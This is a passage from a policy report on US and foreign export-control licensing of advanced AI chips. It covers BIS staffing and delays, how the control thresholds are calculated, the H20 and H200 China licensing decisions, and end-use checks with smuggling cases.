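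BIS answered 35,516 enquiries in fiscal 2025, 4,755 more than the year before. The increase could reflect better service, or more exporters asking about the status of their applications. Answering enquiries does not replace the technical advisory committees, in which industry specialists advise BIS on technology and regulations. BIS had reportedly cut most of its work with its six committees since 2025, except the one on emerging technology. It also postponed its annual conference for exporters. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) found in November that the Commerce Department was still emphasising enforcement and engaging less with industry.

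Reduced contact harms the licensing office as well as the exporter. Companies that cannot get advice are more likely to apply when they don't need to, or to submit forms with mistakes. Respondents told CSIS that BIS was short of semiconductor specialists, and an agency in that position loses a source of free expertise when it stops meeting the people who design the chips.

### Staff shortages and policy delays

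A shortage of officers and a lack of policy direction should cause different kinds of delay. When an agency has too few officers, applications for most destinations wait before anyone picks them up. When leaders have not settled a policy, applications go through the ordinary review but stop near the end, mainly those for countries where the policy is unsettled.

The companies surveyed by CSIS complained of long waits before BIS assigned an officer, which suggests a staff shortage. Several also said that applications for China seemed stuck at final approval while BIS's leaders worked out their policy. Companies that listed China as a primary market reported a median review time of 210 days, against 135 for the others. This gap is at best weak evidence that the policy caused delays, because the second group had only seven companies and sales to China can raise harder security questions. Even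 135 days is well over the limit, so China policy is unlikely to explain all of the delay.

Some delays would have occurred even with more staff. Shortly after the administration took office in January 2025, licensing officers were told to suspend all processing. Transport Topics reports that the pause lasted months and was in effect in March, citing a person familiar with the matter and photographs of an officer's written procedures.

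Kessler's role is another possible cause. Earlier heads of BIS rarely looked at individual applications. According to several of Bloomberg's sources, Kessler insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence, and acquired an IT system to speed up these checks. BIS handles more than a hundred applications a day, and reviewing a hundred at five minutes each would take more than eight hours. The sources also said that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, often demanded to make the final decision.

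The person familiar with BIS's operations denied the account of Lutnick's involvement. They accepted that the administration had taken more control over the agency's work, but said that this had not caused a backlog. The White House told Bloomberg that the days of "rubberstamping" were over. A new administration is entitled to examine sales more closely than the last one did. If it has decided against a sale, though, BIS can refuse the licence and give its reasons. The exporter can then respond or look for another customer, but it has no reasons to respond to while its application is held without a decision.

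The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) lists staff turnover and the shutdown among several factors behind the slower pace, but does not state how much each contributed. The dates give a rough idea. Processing times rose from 38 to 60 days while the licensing staff stayed flat and controls on Russia and China expanded, so the growing workload probably accounts for much of that rise. The departures of 2025 very likely made the delays worse, particularly for chips. But the longest waits seem to come from decisions only the leadership can make, so hiring more officers would not shorten them.

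In a July 2026 letter, Warren asked BIS how many employees had left, whether reduced staffing had caused the longer licensing times, and whether the interagency dispute committees still met regularly. The answers would matter for any AI agreement, because a government could promise to fund a licensing office generously and still leave its officers without a policy to apply.

### A proposed law on processing times

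Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, and Darrell Issa, a Republican, introduced the *BIS Licensing Efficiency Act of 2026* in the U.S. House of Representatives on 15 April 2026. The bill would require BIS to decide licence applications within 90 days, according to congress.wiki, a site that summarises legislation. If BIS had not decided after 120 days, it would have to tell the applicant why. GAO would audit the licensing process and publish its findings within a year.

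The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill, according to the committee Democrats' *Meeks Issues Statement on Passage of Democratic Export Control Bills*. Meeks later proposed similar provisions as an amendment. In the text held by the House Rules Committee, licensing officers with relevant subject expertise "shall play an essential role" in reviewing every application.

The reporting duty may be the most useful part. According to CongressDocket, BIS would report every quarter how many applications were at each stage, including those on hold, those a licensing officer had signed off, and those a superior had countersigned. A backlog awaiting an officer's sign-off would suggest a shortage of staff, while a backlog awaiting countersignature would show that the delay was higher up. BIS would also have to publish median and average processing times by country and control list entry,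 so many easy approvals could no longer hide a few very slow ones.

The 90-day deadline would probably achieve less, since BIS already has one. A stricter deadline could push officers to approve sales before they finish checking them, or to return applications without action and restart the count. The requirement for expert officers depends on BIS being able to find and keep them. The congress.wiki summary warns that the reporting and audit could take staff away from licensing.

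### Licensing offices in other countries

Staff numbers are hard to compare between countries, partly because governments divide the work differently. In the Netherlands, a customs office processes applications under policy set by the foreign ministry. Singapore's customs service issues permits for strategic goods itself. In both countries, the number of licensing staff depends on which customs officials are counted.

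Germany's BAFA also pays out energy subsidies, so its total headcount overstates its export control staff. Japan's economy ministry handles some applications in regional bureaus. In India, the Directorate General of Foreign Trade licenses most dual-use items after a working group from several ministries considers the application. Malaysia has a strategic trade secretariat in its trade ministry, but specialist regulators issue the permits for some goods. A small secretariat may therefore be able to draw on a good deal of expertise from other bodies, or it may spend weeks waiting for them to reply.

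| Office or group | Yearly workload | Licensing staff | Decision time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | About 30,500 applications processed, 2025 | 218 funded positions, fiscal 2024 | Average of 62 days, 2025 |
| United Kingdom | 15,010 decisions on standard individual licences, 2025 | — | Target: 70% within 20 working days |
| EU members that supplied data (not all 27) | 18,549 individual licences, 2024 | "Stable" compared with 2023 | — |
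| Germany | — | — | — |
| Netherlands | — | — | — |
| Latvia | — | — | — |
| Japan | — | — | — |
| India | — | — | — |
| Singapore | — | — | — |
| Malaysia | — | — | — |

Dashes mark missing comparable figures. The British total includes military goods and applications that turned out to need no licence, while the EU total counts only dual-use licences that governments granted. The two totals therefore can't show which officials work harder.

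CSIS respondents who knew about foreign timelines said that most allied governments finished their reviews in 60 days or less, while US reviews took six to twelve months or longer. This is the most direct comparison of speed available, but it comes from American companies complaining about their own government. Their foreign sales may also have been easier cases.

EU members reported that the number of staff administering and enforcing the dual-use regulation was stable in 2024, according to the European Commission. Reported infringements rose from 192 to 270 over the same year. Exporters may have broken the rules more often, or the same number of staff may have caught more infringements.

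A stable total can also hide large differences between countries. Noerr's *The Commission's report on the implementation of the recast dual use regulation*, a law firm comment, notes that some member states collect export data differently from others or not at all, and that national authorities have treated comparable applications differently. Without a count of its licences, an office will have trouble showing that it needs more staff to process them.

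### How small offices manage

The EU control list has more than 1,800 items in ten categories. A country with three licensing officers cannot employ a specialist for each category, so the same person may have to assess both bacterial toxins and radar components. If one officer leaves, the office may lose all its expertise in a field such as electronics.

Small offices can reduce the problem by making fewer individual decisions. The European Commission counted 133,470 dual-use authorisations and notifications in 2024, and about 85% of them came under general licences. By value, global licences were the largest type, at 47% of authorised trade. A company that wants a global licence must first draft an internal compliance programme and submit it to the authorities. Relying on exporters' own checks is sensible for routine trade with reliable companies, but the licensing office must be able to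 tell which companies are reliable.

Small countries also benefit from sharing systems and expertise. The Commission's electronic licensing system spares small members such as Latvia and Slovenia the cost of building their own. Since December 2022 it has been able to exchange data with national customs systems, so border officers can check licences automatically. Experts from the member states and the Commission also decide together, case by case, whether an unlisted product counts as surveillance technology, which gives small countries access to expertise they could not afford alone.

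Officers learn from the cases they handle. In 2024, the largest group of individual EU licences was for materials processing (5,891), followed by telecommunications and information security (4,405) and special materials (4,293). Officers in Europe therefore get plenty of practice with machine tools and encryption. Many offices will receive very few applications for AI chips in a year, so their officers will have little chance to learn what a normal order looks like.

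In February 2024 Norway told the EU that it planned a new department for export control and sanctions, which would bring together analysis, licensing and enforcement. Combining these functions could help a small country use its specialists for more than one task, but the same officials might then have to advise exporters and investigate them.

### What the country indices measure

The UN committee that oversees Security Council Resolution 1540 keeps a matrix for each state, recording whether the state has laws and enforcement measures against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. These matrices cover far more countries than the licensing statistics do. Much of the information comes from governments themselves, and the committee does not present the matrices as a measure of compliance. An entry can show that a country has a licensing authority, but not how many officers the authority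 has or whether they have ever refused an application.

The Peddling Peril Index, from the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, ranks about 200 countries and territories. It scores them on international commitments, legislation, ability to monitor and detect strategic trade, ability to prevent proliferation financing, and enforcement. The ranking gives a useful first impression of which countries have no serious system.

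However, a country can score well on commitments and legislation by joining agreements and copying a good law, which costs much less than hiring engineers. The index also covers customs, banking and the courts, so a country with a weak licensing office could still rank high overall. Because composite scores change slowly, a country that lost its only semiconductor specialist last month would probably keep its rank.

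Neither source can therefore replace a count of officers, specialists and pending cases. Governments that want to know whether their partners could administer an AI control would learn more by giving every office the same ten mock applications and comparing the answers. Two or three of the applications could name a false end user or give a misleading chip specification. The exercise would test judgement directly without requiring anyone to disclose intelligence or commercial secrets.

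### Training and assistance programmes

Richer governments have paid for years to strengthen licensing offices in other countries. The US State Department's Export Control and Related Border Security (EXBS) programme has helped foreign governments draft control laws, train licensing and customs officials, and obtain equipment for detecting illicit shipments. This breadth is useful because licensing has little effect if customs officers never check for licences. But equipment such as radiation detectors at ports doesn't help licensing officers assess buyers, so a programme's total budget is a poor measure of how much it improves licensing.

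The EU's Partner-to-Partner export control programme puts more emphasis on contact between officials. In October 2024 it brought partner countries to Brussels for two days on catch-all controls and the compliance programmes that companies need to apply them. Catch-all controls were a good choice of subject because they depend on recognising suspicious sales, which people learn mostly from cases, whereas an officer can learn to use a control list largely by reading it.

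The evidence that meetings and workshops improve licensing is much weaker than the evidence that they take place. The European Commission says that the Brussels meeting strengthened networking, raised awareness and built capacity. In its account of the meeting, it does not say whether the participating offices later used catch-all controls more often or more accurately. Better licensing decisions are harder to record than attendance or the number of workshops, because preventing a dangerous sale may leave no visible result.

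A convincing evaluation would compare the same office before and after the training, and ideally also compare it with a similar office that had not yet been trained. Evaluators could check whether officers classified more items correctly, asked for better evidence about end users, and decided routine cases faster. They would also have to check again a few years later, since officials change jobs. The American departures show how quickly an office can lose skills that took a decade to build. Software and written procedures remain, but a newcomer still needs somebody to explain why one order for a machine tool is ordinary and another is not.

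## Licensing AI chips

Like the exporter of a reactor vessel, an exporter of AI chips first compares the product with a control list. The American entry is ECCN 3A090, which covers integrated circuits with one or more digital processing units, including graphics processors, tensor processors and neural processors. BIS wrote the entry as a national control, and none of the four regimes has adopted it.

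### How the entry measures a chip

Total processing performance (TPP) measures a chip's theoretical peak speed at the basic step of AI computation, which is to multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bit length of the numbers multiplied

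The formula multiplies by 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Many AI chips run about twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, so their makers gain little by quoting a different format. If a chip's score differs between formats, the highest one counts.

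Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's silicon area in square millimetres. Only logic silicon made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used in advanced chips, counts towards the area. Without this second measure, a buyer could build a powerful system from many small, efficient chips that each stayed below the TPP limit.

| Entry | TPP | Performance density |
| --- | --- | --- |
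| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

These thresholds are as of February 2025. In November 2026, BIS changed which destinations require a licence, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists no change to the thresholds among that rule's main provisions.

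A chip with a TPP below 4,800 falls outside both parts of the entry if its maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centres. Classification can therefore depend on how the maker markets the chip as well as on the hardware.

BIS published the February 2025 text to correct an error in its January licence table. The table's first line covered "the entire entry, except 3A090.a", but BIS had meant it to cover 3A090.a itself. Another section of the regulations stated the requirement correctly, but an exporter who read only the table would have concluded that the most powerful chips were exempt.

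A factory that makes chips to another company's design may not know how fast they are. BIS therefore tells chip factories and packaging companies to presume that an advanced logic chip belongs in 3A090.a. They can overcome the presumption with a data sheet from a designer that BIS has approved or authorised, or in some cases by attesting that the packaged chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion. A factory can estimate the transistor count from the chip's area and its own manufacturing process. The November 2026 rule narrowed these options for chips from designers that BIS has not approved or authorised.

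### Calculating the H100 and the H20

Nvidia's data sheet for the large-server version of the H100 lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second. That figure relies on "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero. BIS counts only performance without the shortcut, which is half that figure, or 1,979 trillion. Multiplying 1,979 by the operations' bit length, 8, gives a TPP of 15,832. Dividing the TPP by the area of the chip's silicon, 814 square millimetres, gives a performance density of about 19.4.

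Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers. It uses the same size of silicon but performs only 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second.

| | H100 | H20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8-bit operations per second, in trillions | 1,979 | 296 |
| TPP | 15,832 | 2,368 |
| Silicon area, in square millimetres | 814 | 814 |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| Entry | 3A090.a | Neither 3A090.a nor 3A090.b |
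| Memory bandwidth, in gigabytes per second | 3,350 | 4,000 |

The H20 falls below the 2,400 threshold by 32 points, or just over 1%. Its large area also helps keep it off the list. With the same TPP on 700 square millimetres of silicon, its density would be about 3.4 and it would need a licence under 3A090.b. A designer can therefore legally take a chip off the list by leaving part of the silicon idle.

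The last row of the table matters because TPP leaves out memory. When a model generates text, the chip repeatedly reads the model's weights from memory, and how fast it can do this often limits the speed of the whole system. The H20 has only 15% of the H100's TPP but can move more data per second, so it can be the better chip for some text generation.

### From the first rule to the H20 letter

The H20 was Nvidia's second attempt to supply China with chips just below the thresholds. In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) introduced controls on chips that exceeded thresholds for both processing performance and the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept most of the processing performance of its leading chips but had slower links. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) replaced those parameters with the present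 ones, which covered both chips, and Nvidia then produced the H20.

In April 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2024) adjusted the exceptions that let some listed chips move without an individual licence. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have extended licensing worldwide, but BIS announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.

In April 2025, BIS told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to send the H20 to China. Nvidia disclosed the requirement to investors, along with an expected charge of up to $5.5 billion. The requirement also covered other Nvidia chips that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed. BIS therefore controlled chips based on features that TPP does not measure, without changing 3A090.

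An is-informed letter lets BIS respond quickly to a chip designed to avoid a threshold, because BIS doesn't need a new measure that fits every manufacturer. But the letter binds only the company that receives it. A competitor with a similar chip can keep selling until it gets its own letter, and a foreign licensing office has no published text to copy. A few months after the H20 letter, the administration agreed to license the chip in return for 15% of the revenue, so the company that had received the letter could again apply for a license.

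### The 2026 policy for H200-class chips

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X chips to China for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security published the policy five weeks later in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The chips stayed on the control list and still needed licences, but officers would review qualifying applications case by case instead of presuming denial.

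To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 and a bandwidth of 4,800. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000, so BIS evidently set the limits just above it. Nvidia's newer B200 is well over both limits, with a TPP of about 36,000 and a bandwidth of about 8,000.

The policy of case-by-case review covers only exports from the United States to end users in China or Macau. Alibaba could get case-by-case review for H200s going to a data centre in Shanghai, but its subsidiary in Singapore would face a presumption of denial for the same chips. BIS probably set this limit because the policy depends on testing in the United States, though that doesn't explain why it excluded shipments from California to Singapore.

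The exporter must make nine certifications. The last column of this table is an assessment of what a licensing officer could confirm from a desk in Washington.

| Condition | Evidence from the exporter | What an officer can confirm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The chip is within the limits | Specifications, and a laboratory certificate before shipment | Nearly everything |
| Exports will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity | Supply data | Whether the company's figures agree with one another |
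| Computing power sent to China is at most half that shipped to American customers, for the same chip | Shipment totals since launch | The arithmetic, and shipments that customs has recorded |
| No military or weapons use | A confirmation, and the buyer's customer-screening procedures | Known links, if intelligence agencies have them |
| No remote access for prohibited parties | A list of intended remote users from China, Russia and six other places | The names, but not who later logs in |
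| Cloud providers and their customers keep models trained on the chips from undisclosed users | A verification through the buyer | Very little |
| The site is secure | A description | Little without a visit |

The laboratory test is the strongest of these checks. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial stake in the sale. It can test a sample that it chooses from each batch. Because of the test, chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the United States on their way to China.

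The condition on factory capacity depends on what the factory would have made for American customers if it had not made chips for China, which no officer can observe. The condition on trained models is even harder to check. It applies when the buyer rents out computing power, as Alibaba does, and forbids transferring model weights to anyone not named on the licence unless BIS agrees. Alibaba publishes the weights of many of its models for anyone to download. Publishing a model trained on licensed H200s would seem to break the condition, but an officer could not tell from the published file which chips had trained it.

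BIS promises to "routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements", by whatever methods it thinks appropriate. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that chip controls in general rely on an ability to verify end use after a sale and detect diversion, which the controls do not provide. The January policy requires more paperwork on both points but does not supply that ability. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year and estimated the extra paperwork for all of them at 28.3 hours, or 17 minutes each, which is hard to believe for an application with nine certifications.

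### The approvals released in November 2026

Licence applications are normally confidential, but on 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the export control statute to publish those for AI chips bound for China. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

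The exact total was 879,868 chips across 21 applications, according to the Associated Press story in Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). That is about 42,000 chips per application. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) gives the largest named buyers:

| Buyer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips |
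| --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | — |
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000, through a subsidiary |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000, through a subsidiary |
| Baidu | 43,000 | — |
| BYD | 4,000 | — |
| DiDi | — | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | — | 75,000 |

Dashes mean that EconoTimes reported no approval. The rows add up to 572,000 chips, so other buyers account for about 308,000.

The same figure appears seven times. Companies as different as a ride-hailing service and a cloud provider are unlikely to have needed exactly 75,000 chips each, so BIS probably set a ceiling for each buyer and supplier. A ceiling limits the damage from any one mistaken approval, and officers don't have to decide how many chips a buyer can plausibly use. They could still check the quantity requested against the buyer's power supply. At 700 watts each, 75,000 H200s draw more than 50 megawatts before cooling, and a buyer without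 a site that can supply that much power would need to explain how it plans to use them.

BIS approved about a quarter of the chips requested. Under the 50% cap, it could have approved them all only if American customers had already received about 6.8 million of the same models. The approvals run from December 2025 to May 2026, so any granted before 15 January 2026 came before BIS published the conditions.

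The tables, dated 11 May 2026, list the transactions as "Approved, not shipped". In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told the committee that shipments had begun but were "very few", Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters. The Chinese government held back import approvals and chips piled up in Hong Kong, according to *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026). By November, Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China, although it still had unused approvals. For much of the year, the Chinese government may have restricted this trade more than BIS did.

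The committee objected that Alibaba, Tencent and other approved buyers were on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), citing Bloomberg Law, reports that some were added to the list only after BIS had approved their licences. The list does not by itself bar an export, and its definition differs from the one BIS uses for military end users. Even so, the two departments' conclusions about these companies are hard to reconcile. The committee also accused Nvidia of proposing to rely on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" to make its sales, but the committee's announcement did not name them.

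### Reported pressure on licensing staff

In the same week, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Kessler had pressed staff in recent months to speed up H200 approvals. It cited three unnamed people with knowledge of the matter. According to Stanciuc's summary of the report, two of them said Kessler had in some cases told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections. Stanciuc's publication had not verified the account.

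In a statement on 20 November, BIS responded to the committee's release by defending its "long track record of transparency with Congress" and pointing to the January rule's additional security requirements. The statement, as quoted by Broadband Breakfast, did not address the claim about Kessler. Nvidia said that the review had taken more than half a year and that the approvals came with strict conditions.

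The two accounts can both be true, even though half a year is not fast. The Information described recent months, while the committee's tables stop in May, so the alleged pressure may have concerned later applications. Both accounts also fit the earlier reports that Kessler wanted to review nearly every licence himself, since an official with that much control can delay ordinary applications and hurry a favoured one.

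Approving a sale over a department's objection does not necessarily break the rules, because a department that loses a dispute can appeal to a higher level. The important missing fact is whether Defense, Energy or State appealed. The dispute procedure worked as designed if they lost a vote, but not if officials discouraged them from appealing or approved licences without using the procedure.

### Did foreign subsidiaries need licences?

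On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance saying that companies needed a licence to supply advanced AI chips to any firm with a Chinese parent, wherever the firm was. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) traces the guidance to an anonymous memo, "The floodgates have quietly opened", which began circulating in Washington two days earlier. The memo alleged that the administration had left Chinese companies free to buy the most advanced chips.

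BIS had required these licences since November 2023. The AI Diffusion Rule then moved the requirement into a new worldwide system, which BIS declined to enforce from May 2025 but did not formally repeal. Some distributors and assemblers wondered whether the old requirement had lapsed along with the new system, which would have left a loophole. Chinese companies had meanwhile set up subsidiaries in Singapore, Malaysia and elsewhere, and some of these had obtained advanced chips.

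BIS maintained that the requirement had applied throughout. Tech Times, citing Bloomberg, reports that other officials spent the week disputing whether the administration's policy had opened a gap. Tech Times also reports that the gap lasted nearly 18 months, but the period from May 2025 to May 2026 is about a year.

BIS seems to have had the better legal case. The text of 3A090 still required a licence to export the most powerful chips anywhere, and the older rule required one for firms with Chinese parents, so a Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company needed a licence under either rule. The January 2026 rule also set a presumption of denial for applications to supply such firms, which would make no sense if nobody had to apply. But a company could reasonably have been confused. Morrison Foerster describes a "lack of clarity" that lasted until BIS formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion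 Rule in November 2026.

If a distributor in Singapore believed it needed no licence, it would not have applied for one, and even a well-staffed licensing office would not have seen the sale. An agreement on AI chips would have to state any suspension of a rule as clearly as the rule itself.

### The same chips in European and British offices

European and British control lists now include advanced computing chips, but licensing officers there probably see fewer of the large first sales, because Nvidia designs its chips in California and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. A European application is more likely to concern servers already in Europe or chips designed by a European company.

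Suppose a data centre in Frankfurt wants to sell its used H200 servers to a buyer in Shanghai. If the chips meet the EU entry, Germany's BAFA has to authorise the export. Even if BAFA approves, the seller also needs a re-export licence from BIS, because the chips remain subject to American law. BIS presumes denial for such re-exports because the January policy covers only exports from the United States.

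The two offices would also apply different tests. EU law has no presumption against exports to China and does not require the seller to show that domestic customers have enough chips. BAFA would look at the end use, the buyer and the risk of diversion, as it would for a machine tool. The British office would apply its eight criteria in the same way, with no published limit on chips per buyer.

For a chip just below the thresholds, the nearest British equivalent to the H20 letter is the military end-use control. This control has covered China since 2022, but it applies only where officials suspect a military use, whereas the H20 letter applied to every Chinese customer, including those with purely commercial plans.

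Outsiders cannot yet judge how European offices handle chips. The EU's latest licensing statistics are for 2024, the year before it created the entry.

### How far this differs from older dual-use licensing

Much of the work of licensing AI chips resembles that of licensing reactor vessels. The officer checks the product against numerical thresholds and assesses the buyer and any intermediary. American officers get better technical evidence about an H200 chip than about most goods, because an independent laboratory tests the chip before export.

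Sums this large are not new either. According to VnExpress, between November 2020 and April 2021 suppliers to Huawei received 113 American licences worth $61 billion, an average of about $540 million each, and suppliers to the chipmaker SMIC received 188 worth nearly $42 billion. BIS said at the time that licences generally last four years and that exporters leave many of them partly unused, so the gap between approved and shipped chips also has precedents.

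Quantity matters differently for chips, because 75,000 linked chips can train models that 1,000 could not train in any useful time, whereas a second reactor vessel lets a pesticide maker produce more pesticide. The closest older parallel is probably the gas centrifuge, since a few centrifuges enrich very little uranium and several thousand can supply a weapons programme. An officer reviewing one chip order therefore needs to know what the same buyer has received under other licences, from other suppliers and through its subsidiaries. In the ByteDance and Tencent approvals, for example, each group obtained a second 75,000 chips through a subsidiary.

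The pace of product change is a sharper difference. BIS rewrote its chip parameters after one year, supplemented them by letter eighteen months later, and added a memory test nine months after that. A regime that takes a year to turn a proposal into national law could not have kept pace. National offices could keep pace under an agreement that let them act first and consult afterwards, though this would create some inconsistency between countries.

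A disputed licence normally reaches the president only after three levels of disagreement. With the H200, the president announced the outcome and the government's share of the proceeds before BIS had written the conditions. An officer who refused such a sale would have been opposing the president's public decision and costing the Treasury money.

The White House sometimes favoured tighter limits on sales. *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) cites sources who said that Trump approved new curbs on chips for China three times while Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, stalled. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, complained publicly that Commerce "has the pen", as The Korea Times (2026) reported in *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*. He added that the president did not want China to have Nvidia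 chips above the H100, although the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had been licensing the H200 for months. But by the middle of November, the Treasury and the National Security Council had written a new rule on renting chips to Chinese companies, according to the bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

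## Checking where licensed chips are and who uses them

When BIS approves a sale of AI chips, it relies on what the exporter and the buyer have said about where the chips will go and who will use them. Afterwards it can compare delivery records with the licence, require regular reports, visit the buyer, and punish companies that break its terms.

### Records, visits and penalties

An exporter must file the details of a shipment electronically before the goods leave the United States. BIS can compare that filing with the licence, the invoice and the carrier's documents, but it is unclear how systematically it does so, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026). The filings show how many chips a buyer has received over the years, not how many it still has. Most buyers do not have to keep an inventory for BIS. The exceptions are data centres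 that BIS has approved in advance as "validated end users", which must keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) describes how BIS conducts its visits, which it calls end-use checks. A specialist searches shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for risky shipments. An export control officer, usually posted at an American embassy or consulate, then visits the buyer, looks for the goods and recommends one of three ratings. "Favourable" means the buyer is complying, "unfavourable" means there are signs it is not, and "unverified" means the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the buyer refused entry or had no office at its stated address. After an unfavourable or unverified rating, the specialist should add the company to an internal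 watch list so that BIS examines later applications naming it more closely.

The Bureau of Industry and Security completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, all but 54 of them after the goods had shipped. The year before, it made more than 1,400 in 60 countries, according to a bill on Congress.wiki.

Few people do this work. BIS had about 11 officers abroad in September 2024, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Wish List Includes More Agents Overseas, Better Analytical Tools, Official Says* (2024), and 12 in June 2025, according to Axios (2025). Officers posted abroad made about 88% of the fiscal 2025 checks, or roughly 1,620. Twelve officers would each have made about 135 checks, more than one every two working days, including travel. At one point a single officer covered all of South-East Asia and Australia, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That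 Can Protect America’s Technological Edge*.

By July 2026 the number had doubled. Kessler (2026) told Congress that BIS had 25 enforcement officials overseas and that the president's budget for fiscal 2027 would pay for 65. Trade staff from elsewhere in the Commerce Department also make some visits. GAO warned in a report on firearms exports that BIS had given these staff no guidance and so could not be sure they were qualified or impartial.

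The inspector general audited checks from fiscal 2022 and 2023 that concerned Russia and Belarus, so the findings are a few years old and aren't specific to AI chips. Officers checked less than 1% of all exported items, though most exports carry little risk and BIS tries to aim its visits at the rest. The failures to follow up on checks are more serious. Of 94 checks rated unverified, 15 did not lead to an entry on the watch list, and 19 led to one only after the auditors asked. One entry took 706 days. Without an entry, the licensing officer would have had no warning if a buyer that had failed a check applied again through another exporter.

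BIS imposed $108 million in administrative penalties in calendar 2025, up from $10 million in 2024. The maximum fine is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000 per violation, which BIS's head of enforcement considers too low, according to the Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls*. If a smuggler makes a 20% profit on a shipment and keeps it even when caught, a fine of twice the shipment's value makes the trade unprofitable on average only if the chance of paying it is above 10%. Prison is a stronger deterrent, but only for people American authorities can arrest or extradite.

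### Resale, movement and rental

AI chips are harder to check than chemical equipment. An officer who finds a 6,300-litre reactor bolted to the floor of a pesticide factory has learned most of what the licensing agency wanted to know. Chips are small and look alike, and their owner can sell them, move them to another building or rent them to someone on another continent.

Nvidia sells some chips directly to the companies that will use them, but others pass through server builders, a few large distributors and many small resellers. Nvidia is not liable for what a reseller does unless it has "knowledge" of a planned diversion, though it cannot protect itself by ignoring warning signs. American law also binds foreign resellers, but BIS would usually need the local government's help to trace chips through their records.

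Even inspectors who visit a site can be deceived. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers made by the American company Super Micro to China through companies in South-East Asia. According to the indictment, as Avellar and Grunewald describe it, the conspirators prepared for an inspection by setting out dummy servers with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One of the accused allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

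Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, allegedly passed more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through its regional subsidiaries, according to Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*. At the FBI's request, Indonesian officials searched one subsidiary and found server racks without their processors, which suggests that nobody had ever installed the chips there. Megaspeed is also suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips, according to McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*. An inspector could miss remote access even after checking every rack and serial number, because the chips could all be in place. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it is cooperating with American inspections.

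Other governments in the region have mostly acted after suspicions arose. Malaysia's trade ministry said on 13 November 2026 that it was checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported chips from the country and, if so, whether lawfully. Thailand's vice minister for commerce promised closer scrutiny of data centres. These steps are useful, but neither is a routine programme of visits like the American one.

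Rental also raised a legal problem. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS took the position in 2009, and again in 2014, that its export regulations did not cover providing computing power over a network. A Chinese company that could not get a licence for H100 chips could therefore usually rent them in Malaysia.

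### The rule of 19 November 2026

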